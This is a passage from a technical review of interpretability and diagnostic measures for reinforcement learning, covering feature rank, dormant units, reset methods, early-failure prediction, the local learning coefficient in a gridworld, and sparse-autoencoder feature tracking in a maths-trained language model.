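Unlike this capacity, feature rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and stayed higher in ordinary Pong. In a version of Pong with sparser rewards, one agent's representation collapsed early, and the agent learned the game only after the representation recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough rank appears necessary for progress but does not guarantee it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that in some cases a network's rank rose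 while its ability to fit certain new targets declined, so rank is an imperfect substitute for the slower test.

Sokar and colleagues traced dormant units to training targets that keep changing. In an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training. When they shuffled the labels from time to time, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. It also rose in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded play, so changes in the input data do not seem to be the main cause. It did not rise when those agents had fixed random targets.

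Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agent's score. The harm appeared when the network had to learn something else. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant units to copy a good agent, its performance worsened over time, while a newly initialized network kept improving. The networks also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that dormancy caused the difference in performance.

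These explanations are compatible, since the same symptoms probably have more than one cause. The classifier had moving targets but no bootstrapping, and the networks that Kumar and colleagues restarted in each round lost rank even though they carried nothing over from earlier targets.

Moalla and colleagues found that the policy network's rank also declined in PPO, in five of six Atari games and seven of eight configurations of MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies. The inputs to the units in the penultimate layer had grown steadily before the rank declined. Training for more passes over each batch of experience sped up both changes, and in some cases the policy then failed altogether.

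After such a failure, nearly all the penultimate units output zero. The action probabilities then depend only on the output layer's biases, so they are the same on every screen. They are also spread widely over the actions, which an engineer could mistake for healthy exploration. Checking whether the probabilities differ between screens would reveal the problem.

PPO's clipping is meant to prevent sudden damage by ignoring samples whose probabilities have already changed too much. But if many screens have almost the same activations, an update for one screen also changes the probabilities for the others, including any that clipping ignores. Moalla and colleagues found that clipping became less reliable as the representation collapsed, which made the collapse worse. They reduced these failures by limiting how much the inputs to the penultimate units could change between updates. This experiment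 is better evidence of a causal link than the matching curves.

### Depth, data and the shape of the representation

The problem persists in larger networks. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different depths with PQN, a relative of DQN that needs no replay buffer. Deeper networks had more dormant units, lower rank and much lower scores, and their gradients had almost vanished. The researchers then added connections that carry the image features directly to every later layer, and switched to an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account. Together, these changes improved scores in 90% of 57 Atari games, by a median of 83%. Weak gradients are therefore a plausible cause of the low scores, the dormant units and the low rank.

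*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* explains why a lopsided representation may make learning harder. Suppose only the output weights are learning, and let e be the gap between them and the weights that would currently be best. Then

de/dt = −2Σe − Σ⁻¹ db/dt

where Σ describes how much the features vary in each direction and db/dt is the drift in the targets. If the variance is 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another, an error in the weaker direction shrinks 19 times more slowly, and the same drift has 19 times the effect there.

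The study added a training penalty that pushes the activations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in all directions. In PQN, this raised the rank, reduced the number of inactive units and improved learning in 51 of 57 Atari games. A method that only equalised the spread helped less, so the higher rank doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Collecting more varied data can also improve the readings. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) had PPO agents play in more copies of a game at once. Rank rose, dormancy fell and scores improved. With PQN, the same change slightly improved some of the readings but barely affected the scores. A better rank or dormancy reading therefore doesn't prove that the agent is better.

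### Resetting inactive units

ReDo, a method designed by Sokar and colleagues, repairs dormant units. It periodically looks for them, gives each one new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero. A unit whose activation was exactly zero had no effect on the output before the reset and has none immediately afterwards, so the agent keeps what it has learned. The unit can then start to learn again.

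The benefit was greatest when the *replay ratio*, the number of training updates per step of play, was high. Raising the ratio from its usual 0.25 to 2 made DQN's performance collapse without resets, but DQN benefited from the extra updates when it used ReDo.

Liu and colleagues found that this method works poorly in some newer networks, for three reasons:

- **Branches.** Some networks add the outputs of several branches together before measuring the activation, so the sum doesn't show what each branch contributes.
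- **Other activation functions.** The usual function, ReLU, turns every negative input into exactly zero. With other functions, a unit whose output is close to zero may still be learning.
- **Normalisation.** Layers that rescale activations to a common range hide how large a unit's original output was.

In BRO-net, a network with both branches and normalisation, trained to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo missed many units with weak gradients and reset many with strong ones, which were still learning. ReGraMa, a version that selects units by gradient, achieved higher returns on four such tasks. It also outperformed ReDo in an agent whose policy was a diffusion model, and in agents with other activation functions. Removing the units with weak gradients from BRO-net during training reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the gradient score identifies units the agent does not need.

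The two methods performed about equally well in plain ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that a unit whose output is always zero has no gradient. The proof holds for the gradient at the unit's input, before ReLU, but their printed formula uses the gradient at its output, which can be nonzero.

The evidence for ReGraMa has some weaknesses. Most comparisons use three or four runs per task, and the threshold varies between experiments. The returns are more independent evidence than the charts showing fewer inactive units after ReGraMa resets. Those charts are weak support because they measure inactivity with the same score that ReGraMa uses to choose which units to reset.

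Resets don't suit every algorithm. Mayor and colleagues cite work by Juliani and Ash in which several remedies for plasticity loss often failed, and some were worse than doing nothing, in algorithms such as PPO that train only on fresh experience.

### Can an early reading predict a failure?

A measure is more useful if it changes well before a run fails, not just as it fails. Bu and colleagues looked for early warnings in 612 training runs in which agents controlled simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The runs used soft actor-critic (SAC) or TD3, two algorithms that combine a policy, a Q-value critic and a replay buffer. They gave the critics 2,048 units per hidden layer and no normalisation to make failures common enough to study. A program called the guard stopped any run whose critic loss exceeded 10⁸ or whose average |Q| exceeded 10⁶.

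They compared 234 SAC runs of 30,000 steps each, covering five tasks and replay ratios from 2 to 16. The guard stopped 30 of these runs. It stopped none of the 56 runs on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, even though about 77% of the critic's units were dormant in that task and the critic's rank had fallen by roughly 60 to 70%. At a replay ratio of 16, the median return in HalfCheetah kept rising when training continued to 60,000 steps.

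The results only partly support the title's claim that rank collapse is recoverable. Most of the fall in HalfCheetah happened as soon as learning began, when the critic replaced its random initial features. The agent survived that drop, but the rank fell by only 5 to 10% afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether an agent can survive a large drop later. One of four HalfCheetah runs that continued to 200,000 steps also ended with less than half its best return, although the guard never stopped it.

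To test prediction, Bu and colleagues used 64 runs of Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and 32 of Ant, a four-legged body. All runs used a replay ratio of 4, and those within each task differed only in their random seed. The guard stopped 31 of the Walker2d runs and 11 of the Ant runs within 80,000 steps. Learning began at step 5,000, and the researchers took their readings at step 15,000.

In the table, accuracy is roughly the chance that a measure ranks a run the guard later stopped higher than a run it didn't stop. Guessing would score 0.5. The savings are the training steps avoided by abandoning suspicious runs at step 15,000, minus 80,000 steps for each false alarm.

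| Reading at step 15,000 | Accuracy, Walker2d | Accuracy, Ant | Steps saved, Walker2d | Steps saved, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Q-values | 0.78 | 0.98 | 444,000 | 247,000 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 | 438,000 | 151,000 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 | −261,000 | −80,000 |

The dormancy scores are below 0.5 because of how the researchers fitted and tested the predictions. Without this procedure, the scores were 0.53 and 0.43, close to guessing. Q-value growth was clearly a better warning than dormancy, but the fall in rank after learning began predicted failures about as well as Q-value growth did. The main advantages of Q-values are that logging them adds no overhead and that they saved more steps on Ant.

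In Walker2d, the guard stopped the failing runs 18,000 to 65,000 steps after the reading, with a median of about 45,000. In Ant, the median was about 32,000. At a replay ratio of 16, there was often no lead time, because 12 of 14 Walker2d failures had happened by step 15,000.

The rule based on Q-values abandoned 28 Walker2d runs and missed 9 failures. Six of the 28 were false alarms, meaning that the guard would not have stopped those runs within the 80,000 steps. In Ant, the rule abandoned 11 runs, 1 of them wrongly, and missed 1 failure. The researchers also tried the rule live on 21 new Walker2d seeds, running each seed with and without it. It produced 4 false alarms and missed 1 failure, but saved about a quarter of the steps that perfect foresight would have saved. Some of the runs counted as false alarms might have failed later, since the Q-values of most surviving Walker2d runs were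 still rising at the end.

The rule is hard to reuse. Its threshold for Walker2d corresponds to Q-values growing about 43-fold over 10,000 steps, and lowering this to 36-fold would have turned the saving into a loss. The threshold for Ant, applied to Walker2d, would have abandoned 57 of the 64 runs. Bu and colleagues calculate that the rule would have to be applied to 584 more runs of the same kind to save as much training as was used to set the threshold. For TD3, the prediction was indistinguishable from guessing.

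The rule also predicts runaway Q-values rather than poor performance. Early Q-value growth had almost no correlation with the best return a run reached, and the abandoned Walker2d runs would have reached about the same best returns as the others. An engineer who keeps the best checkpoint from each run could therefore lose good policies by following the rule.

The study also does not establish that growing Q-values are unrecoverable. The guard ended every run it flagged, so we can't know whether those runs would have recovered. In four Ant runs that the guard did not stop, |Q| climbed to between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold, although in three it was rising again at the end.

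Preventing the failure may be simpler than predicting it. The guard stopped 17 of 32 Walker2d runs without critic normalisation, but none of the 32 runs with the same seeds and a normalised critic. However, in pairs where neither run failed, the run with the normalised critic achieved about a third of the other run's return.

Bu and colleagues also tested resets triggered by dormancy in HalfCheetah. Resetting the critic improved the final return in all six pairs of runs. Dormancy was always above the trigger level, so the resets happened every 8,000 steps and the dormancy reading had little to do with the improvement. A trigger based on falling rank never fired.

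### When something is wrong, but not what

These measures can show that a network has changed and roughly when. If the rank drops sharply between two checkpoints, an engineer can focus slower methods, such as probes or attention profiles, on that stretch of training. Rule-based fault checkers automate a similar first step by checking a run's measurements against known symptoms of faults.

None of the measures shows which feature is wrong. Suppose one Pong network has a unit that tracks the height of the ball, and another has a unit that tracks the height of the opponent's paddle. The two heights nearly always match, as in the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found, so in ordinary play the networks would have almost the same activations, ranks and dormancy counts. If both predicted the score well, their Q-values would be almost the same too. Only the network that tracks the paddle would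 fail when the opponent disappeared.

Rank does not identify the units involved, because rotating the activations so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones leaves every singular value unchanged. A dormancy count identifies the inactive units but not what they used to respond to. To find that out, an engineer would have to test them in an earlier checkpoint where they were still active.

Rank and the number of inactive units can also stay steady while an agent is still learning, because it can replace one strategy with another that uses just as many directions and units. The local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the network's current solution, comes from a theory of such transitions.

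## Why learning proceeds in stages: a theory and its test in a gridworld

AlphaZero's probe scores for many chess concepts stayed low for thousands of training steps and then rose quickly. Many networks learn this way, with long plateaus between sudden changes. *Developmental interpretability* is a research programme that tries to explain a network by studying these changes one at a time. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the programme and included the AlphaZero study among its examples.

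They call the sudden changes *phase transitions*, a term from physics. John Wentworth, commenting on their post, gave a practical reason to focus on them. Between transitions, a network changes slowly enough for an observer to extrapolate where it is heading, but extrapolation fails at a transition.

Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways in which the programme could fail. Most of the important structure might form gradually, outside any transition. Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort them. Each transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to reinterpret all of it each time. Or the structures that form might be too isolated from one another for researchers to combine them into an explanation of the final network.

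### What the local learning coefficient measures

The mathematics behind the programme is *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe founded. Roughly, a model is singular if its weights can change in some ways without changing what it computes. Neural networks are singular because, for example, if a hidden unit's output weights are all zero, changing its input weights doesn't affect the network's output. Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how precisely their weights have to be set, so the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity.

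The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures that precision. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum of the loss, w\*, and consider the nearby weight settings whose loss is higher by less than ε. In the simplest case, the volume of these settings shrinks with ε as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. Two losses with only two weights show the difference:

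| Loss | LLC | Volume left when ε falls to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1/16 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both weights have to be near zero in the first case, while in the second either weight can vary widely as long as the other is close to zero, so far more weight settings come close to the minimum loss. A low LLC means a simple solution, one that many weight settings implement almost equally well. Informally, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved.

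Researchers can't compute the LLC of a large network exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the weights around w\* and measuring how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the disturbed copies − loss at w\*)

The number nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low-loss copies. The copies come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes ordinary gradient steps, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w\*.

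### From loss to regret

In January 2026, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They revised the paper in November. Their argument begins by replacing the loss with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the policy's own:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

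They then treat learning as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all of them, the *posterior*, and updates it as evidence arrives. In ordinary inference, the evidence for a set of weights is how probable it makes the data. A policy has a reward instead, so Elliott and colleagues use a rule from control theory in which probability falls exponentially with cost:

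p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n Gₙ(w)) × φ(w)

Here φ is the distribution before any data, n is the number of trajectories (records of whole episodes), and Gₙ is the regret estimated from them. If one policy's estimated regret is 0.01 lower than another's, then after 1,000 trajectories its exponential factor is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as large.

The trajectories used to estimate Gₙ may come from older policies, so each trajectory gets an *importance weight*. To compute it, one divides the candidate policy's probability of choosing each action by the older policy's probability of choosing it, then multiplies these ratios together. Suppose the older policy chose each of three actions with probability 0.5, and the candidate would choose them with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The weight is 0.32/0.125 = 2.56, so this trajectory counts more than twice as much as it would unweighted. The environment's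 own probabilities cancel, so the calculation doesn't require knowing the rules of the game.

These products can become extreme. If every ratio is 1.1, the weight after 64 steps is about 446. Elliott and colleagues avoid this in their experiment by playing new episodes with each disturbed copy of the network.

Their main theorem gives the *free energy* of a region of weights around a local minimum. The lower the free energy, the more posterior probability the region has. For large n it is approximately

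F ≈ nG + λ log n

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and the best understood case is an environment without randomness and a network that can represent an optimal policy. The January paper misstated this condition. The revision corrects it by comparing each trajectory with the best return possible from its own starting state, which matters when some starting states allow higher returns than others. Games with random events may not satisfy the condition. The theorem also requires the network to be a very smooth function of its weights. Networks with sigmoid or GELU activations qualify, but the network in the experiment does not, because it uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

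### When a worse policy is more probable

Take a simple policy with a regret of 0.1 and an LLC of 5, and a complex one with no regret and an LLC of 15. Their free energies develop as follows:

| Trajectories, n | Simple policy | Complex policy | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.0 | 69.1 | overwhelmingly simple |
| 600 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 53 to 1 for simple |
| 647 | 97.1 | 97.1 | about even |
| 700 | 102.8 | 98.3 | 89 to 1 for complex |
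| 1,000 | 134.5 | 103.6 | overwhelmingly complex |

The crossing point depends only on the two differences:

n / log n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in regret) = 10 / 0.1 = 100

which gives n ≈ 647.

With little experience, the simple policy is more probable because more weight settings implement it. The penalty for regret grows with every trajectory, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of the number of trajectories, so the better policy eventually becomes more probable. The change is sudden because probability depends exponentially on free energy. A learner with several such solutions should therefore stay with a simple, poor policy for a long time, then move quickly to a more complex, better one. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and a different starting distribution could delay or remove a transition.

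The same arithmetic may explain why shortcuts can last. For the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied, following the opponent's paddle worked almost as well as following the ball. Suppose the paddle policy's LLC is lower by 10 and its regret is only 0.001 higher. The crossing point then moves from 647 trajectories to about 117,000. These figures are invented, since that study did not measure the LLC.

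### The mouse and the cheese

To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained agents to move a mouse through an empty room of 11 by 11 squares to a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earns 1 point, discounted by the number of steps taken. The cheese lies on a random square in a fraction α of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. The network has 15 convolutional layers, and they trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, without a critic. The room is small enough for them to compute the regret exactly.

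At intermediate values of α, the agents typically went through three phases. At each transition the regret fell sharply and the LLC rose, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean LLC, January | Mean LLC, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| 2b | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 106.8 | 126.2 |
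| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 561.5 | 328.7 |

They also defined phase 2a, in which the agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. The January figures come from 23 agents with α = 0.68 and a discount factor γ of 0.975. For the revision, they trained agents from 25 random seeds with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, and 23 of these went through all three phases. The two columns are not directly comparable because the LLC depends on the mix of episodes as well as on the policy.

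An agent in phase 2b could easily mislead an engineer. It often reaches the cheese, and always does when the cheese is in the corner, but it is really heading for the corner.

### Is the LLC just another measure of regret?

Although the LLC rises whenever the regret falls, it seems to provide information that the regret curve doesn't. In the later parts of phases 2b and 3, the LLC drifted downwards while the regret was nearly constant. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler ways to implement the same policy. General growth of the weights doesn't explain the staircase, because their overall size increased steadily.

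A more direct test used only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2b and 3 are both optimal there, so regret cannot distinguish them. In the January version, the mean LLC in these episodes was 102.5 in phase 2 and 245.7 in phase 3, and Elliott and colleagues concluded that the LLC detects changes in the underlying algorithm. But the phase 3 estimates varied greatly between agents. In the revision, the researchers describe the transition as "frequently visible" in such estimates, warn of much higher variance within and between runs, and drop the result from their conclusion. The idea is promising because engineers would like to detect a new strategy before it affects the score, but this evidence for it is weak.

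The training settings also affected when the agents changed phase. All agents reached phase 1 early. The number of further gradient steps until phase 2b closely followed a simple formula:

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

With α = 0.6, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 delays the transition from about 740 steps to about 1,740. This fits the theory, because when γ is close to 1, a roundabout path reduces the return only slightly. The better policy therefore has a smaller advantage in regret and should take longer to replace the worse one.

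The effect of α fits the theory less well. The January paper argues that a higher α gives the agent more reason to leave phase 1, because the cheese is more often away from the corner. Yet in the fitted formula, a higher α delays the move to phase 2b. Gradient descent may depend more on the number of corner episodes available to learn from than on the advantage in regret.

Some runs also did not follow the usual sequence. With α = 0.68 and γ = 0.99, agents could go straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With α = 0.47 and the same γ, some had not reached phase 3 after 5 billion steps of play.

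### An ideal learner and a real one

The theorem describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights, but the mouse learned by gradient descent, which follows a single path. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post by Hoogland and colleagues, called the relation between Bayesian learning and gradient descent one of the key missing pieces of singular learning theory, and Elliott and colleagues list it as an open problem.

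The argument relies on a conjecture that every sudden change during gradient descent reflects a corresponding change in the Bayesian posterior. If this is true, the local learning coefficient (LLC) should rise when the policy changes, as it did.

The theory's timing does not match training if n is the number of trajectories. Between phases 1 and 2b, the mean LLC in the revision rises by about 98. If regret is 0.1 lower in phase 2b, an ideal learner should switch after about 8,900 trajectories. At the revision's settings, the fitted formula puts the switch at about 990 gradient steps, each using 9,600 trajectories, or 9.5 million in all. The theory may still predict the order of the phases, but n cannot be taken directly from a training log.

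Even the order of the phases is in some doubt. To check that the LLC is not simply proportional to regret, Elliott and colleagues compared how much the LLC rose for each unit of regret removed. The ratio was clearly higher for the step from phase 1 to phase 2b than for the step from phase 2b to phase 3 (p ≈ 0.0001). But this ratio also determines the crossing points. If it is higher for the first step, phase 3 overtakes phase 1 before phase 2b can, and an ideal learner should skip phase 2b, yet most of the agents spent a long time there.

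Errors in the estimates could be responsible. With nβ set to 1,000, as in the revision, an LLC of 329 means the disturbed copies had 0.33 more regret on average than the original. That is a large loss in a game where the maximum return is 1, so the sampling may have extended well beyond the small region around the solution that the LLC is defined to describe.

### How value learning shapes features

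An earlier theory works directly with the learning rule, without a Bayesian learner. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied how bootstrapped value estimates change over time under a fixed policy. In a table with one value per state, the estimates follow

dV/dt = R + γPV − V

where R lists the expected rewards and P the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The error in V is a mixture of patterns across the states, the eigenvectors of P. A pattern with eigenvalue μ shrinks at the rate 1 − γμ.

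Suppose there are two rooms, the agent changes rooms with probability 0.1 at each step, and γ is 0.9. An error shared by both rooms has μ = 1 and shrinks at a rate of 0.1. An error in the difference between the rooms' values has μ = 0.8 and shrinks at a rate of 0.28. After 10 units of time, 37% of the shared error remains, but only 6% of the error in the difference. The values now reflect the connection between the rooms, even if there is no reward anywhere. An agent that learns from complete observed returns, without bootstrapping, shrinks both errors at the same rate, so its values do not come to reflect the connection.

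A deep network learns its features Φ and output weights w together, and predicts values as V = Φw. The update to the features is proportional to w. When rewards are sparse, the network can predict values near zero by making w small, but the features then almost stop changing. This fits the later finding that feature rank fell consistently in games with sparse rewards.

One remedy is to add *auxiliary tasks*, extra predictions that share the same features. Lyle and Rowland proved that with a very large number of value predictions, fixed random output weights and no reward, the features come to span the slowest-fading patterns of P. When they let the output weights learn too, the features did not develop as predicted. On Atari games, agents that also predicted returns for randomly generated rewards performed strongly. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) increased the number of tasks and the size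 of the network together. A linear model using the resulting features performed comparably to established algorithms after about 4 million interactions with the game's reward.

This theory is more specific about features than singular learning theory is, because it identifies the patterns that the features approach. It explains less about abrupt changes of strategy, because it assumes a fixed policy.

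But its equations can produce a plateau followed by a sudden rise. Take one state with a reward of 1 and no future, one feature φ and one weight w:

dφ/dt = (1 − φw)w

dw/dt = (1 − φw)φ

If φ and w both start at 0.0001, each grows slowly at first because the other is small. The predicted value φw stays below 0.1 until about t = 8.1, then reaches 0.9 by t = 10.3. The starting point is close to a *saddle*, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions.

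The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes saddles as a rival explanation for stages. In simplified networks, gradient descent moves from one saddle to the next, learning more complex solutions as it goes. This explanation also predicts a progression from simple to complex, so we can't use the opposing staircases to choose between the two theories.

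Elliott and colleagues' theory treats each plateau as a local minimum, and the LLC is defined only at local minima. Every agent that reached phase 3 had left its earlier plateaus, so either noise pushed it out of a real minimum or it was near a saddle, where a downhill direction always existed. Repeating the runs from a checkpoint in phase 1 with much less noisy gradients could help distinguish these cases. An agent in a real minimum should stay there longer, while one near a saddle should still move downhill.

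### A date without a name, at a high price

The LLC is one number for the whole network. In the gridworld, it shows that the agent changed between phases 2b and 3, but the researchers knew from examining the policy that the change involved the cheese. They had also defined the phases by measuring how close each policy came to a described strategy. An engineer who saw the LLC jump would still need probes or interventions to find out what had changed, as with a drop in feature rank.

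Disturbing only one component's weights at a time, or measuring the loss only on chosen data, can narrow the search. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used these restrictions on a small two-layer language model and found that its components developed along different curves as they specialised. Barez and colleagues note that these refined measurements take a lot of computation and that researchers have so far demonstrated them only on toy models.

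Barez and colleagues also warn that a sudden change in behaviour may result from gradual changes in many of the network's components. They describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers match its movements to known events after training and have not yet used it to predict a transition. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote both the 2023 post and the gridworld study, reported in the discussion of the post that in one toy model the LLC seemed to signal a transition before the network's performance did. He was unsure whether the signal would come early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

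The computation required makes early warning harder still. For each checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues ran five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes in total. This took about 5 GPU-hours, while training an agent from start to finish took about 3 hours on a slightly older GPU. Measuring 20 checkpoints would take about 100 GPU-hours.

The sampling also needs tuning, and can go wrong in several ways:

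- It can improve the policy, so that the disturbed copies have less regret than the original.
- It can wander so far that the copies play no better than a generic policy. This is a particular danger in reinforcement learning, because regret has an upper limit and stops giving information there.
- It can stay so close to the original that noise hides the difference.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) studies networks that suddenly begin to generalise long after fitting their training data. It also needed tuning to keep the estimates numerically stable. An engineer following a new agent would have to find suitable settings without knowing in advance which transitions the LLC should show.

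## Feature tracking in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The Pong agent starts with random weights, so nearly all its useful features form during the run. A large language model starts reinforcement learning with features it learned in *pretraining*, when it was trained to predict text. An engineer following such a run wants to know which of those features the reward strengthens, which it suppresses, and whether it adds new ones.

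When a language model learns by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes at the end, when a *grader* scores the whole response. For a maths problem, the grader can be a short program that checks the final answer. A common algorithm is GRPO, a policy gradient method without a critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

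### Matching features between checkpoints

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is a feature, and z is how active the feature is. Nearly all the z's are zero for any given token.

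Features are hard to follow through training by fitting a new SAE at every checkpoint, because the SAEs can't be compared directly. Feature numbering is arbitrary, so feature 2026 may respond to paragraph breaks in one SAE and to French verbs in the next. Matching features with similar directions only partly solves this, because two SAEs can also divide the same activations differently. One may have a single feature for all brackets where the other has separate features for round and square ones. A feature that seems to appear during training may therefore be an artifact of fitting the later SAE.

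A *crosscoder* avoids the problem by learning one list of features for several checkpoints together. It combines their activations on the same text into one set of feature activations f, then reconstructs each checkpoint with a separate decoder:

f = max(0, E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁

x̂₂ = D₂f + b₂

The length of a feature's direction in each decoder measures how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. If the length is 0.5 in the earlier checkpoint and 1.5 in the later one, the later checkpoint's share of the total is 1.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.75. A share near 0.5 means both checkpoints have the feature, and a share near 1 means the feature is new in the later checkpoint.

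A feature can be present without affecting the output, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) also estimated how much removing each feature would harm a model's grammar at each checkpoint. The paper studied pretraining, not reinforcement learning. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, one feature responds to the word "man". Its share of the total effect was 0.52 after a billion tokens of training, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would have missed the drop.

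Another remedy is SAE-Track, by Xu and colleagues (2025), which fine-tunes a single SAE from one checkpoint to the next so that each feature keeps the same index. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, object that this takes careful training at every checkpoint, and that a dictionary inherited from the previous checkpoint is poorly suited to detecting new features. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one SAE on pooled activations from the base model and all the checkpoints, then freezes it. Each SAE feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, but if training slightly rotates the corresponding feature in the model, the SAE may record the rotation as a loss of strength.

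### One dictionary for a whole maths run

In a study published in September 2026, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems with GRPO. A response earned the reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. They saved the model every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600, which gave 13 checkpoints. Their main SAE reads layer 27 of 28 and has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

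They define the *drift* of a feature f as the change in its average activation over a set of prompts:

Δ_f = ā_f(600) − ā_f(0)

Substantial drift was limited to about ten features. The ones that grew respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of typeset formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. The ones that shrank respond to the things and units named in a problem, and to connecting text. Drift also increased with depth. The largest value was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. (Elsewhere in the paper, the operator feature alone has a drift of 0.47 at layer 27. The comparison of layers used separately trained SAEs, which may explain the difference.)

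Du and colleagues describe the change as gradual, but they report that about 86% of the amplification happened in the first 50 steps. Their checkpoints are 50 steps apart, so most of the change falls between the first two, and one can't tell from the study whether it was smooth or sudden. To watch these features form, an engineer would need to save the model far more often at the start.

Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies formatting. That depends partly on how one sorts the features, since arithmetic operators are arguably part of the mathematics. The dictionary also leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and changes in that portion would not show up as drift in any feature. They trained the dictionary on the last token of each prompt, but named its features from text the model generated afterwards.

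The broad pattern recurs across training algorithms and model sizes. Drift correlated positively between every pair of the four algorithms, with an average correlation of 0.42, and the features that grew in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters also respond mostly to layout and operators. Individual features recur less reliably. Du and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.30 between the most amplified directions from different sparse autoencoder designs, compared with 0.05 for random directions.

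### How much of the gain steering reproduces

To find out whether the amplified features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added their directions to the base model's activations at layer 27:

x′ = x + α(d₁ + d₂ + …)

They scored the answers in two ways. *Strict* accuracy requires a correct answer inside the wrapper, as the reward does, while *lenient* accuracy requires only a correct answer. They also recorded how often the model produced a valid wrapper.

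| | Strict | Lenient | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the wrapper rate. After training, this product is 0.308 × 0.533 = 0.164, close to the measured 0.175. Strict accuracy more than tripled, but nearly all of the gain came from the model using the wrapper more often, and it solved only slightly more problems than before.

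According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but no score in the paper gives that figure. At the best dose, steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142 and reinforcement learning raised it by 0.125, so steering recovered about 114% of the gain. The excess is not meaningful, because the confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, on which the steered model got 23 right and the trained one 21, and Du and colleagues picked the best of four doses after seeing the results. The experiment supports the claim that a fixed push along a few directions is enough to make this model present its answers in the way the grader requires. Random directions did not have the same effect.

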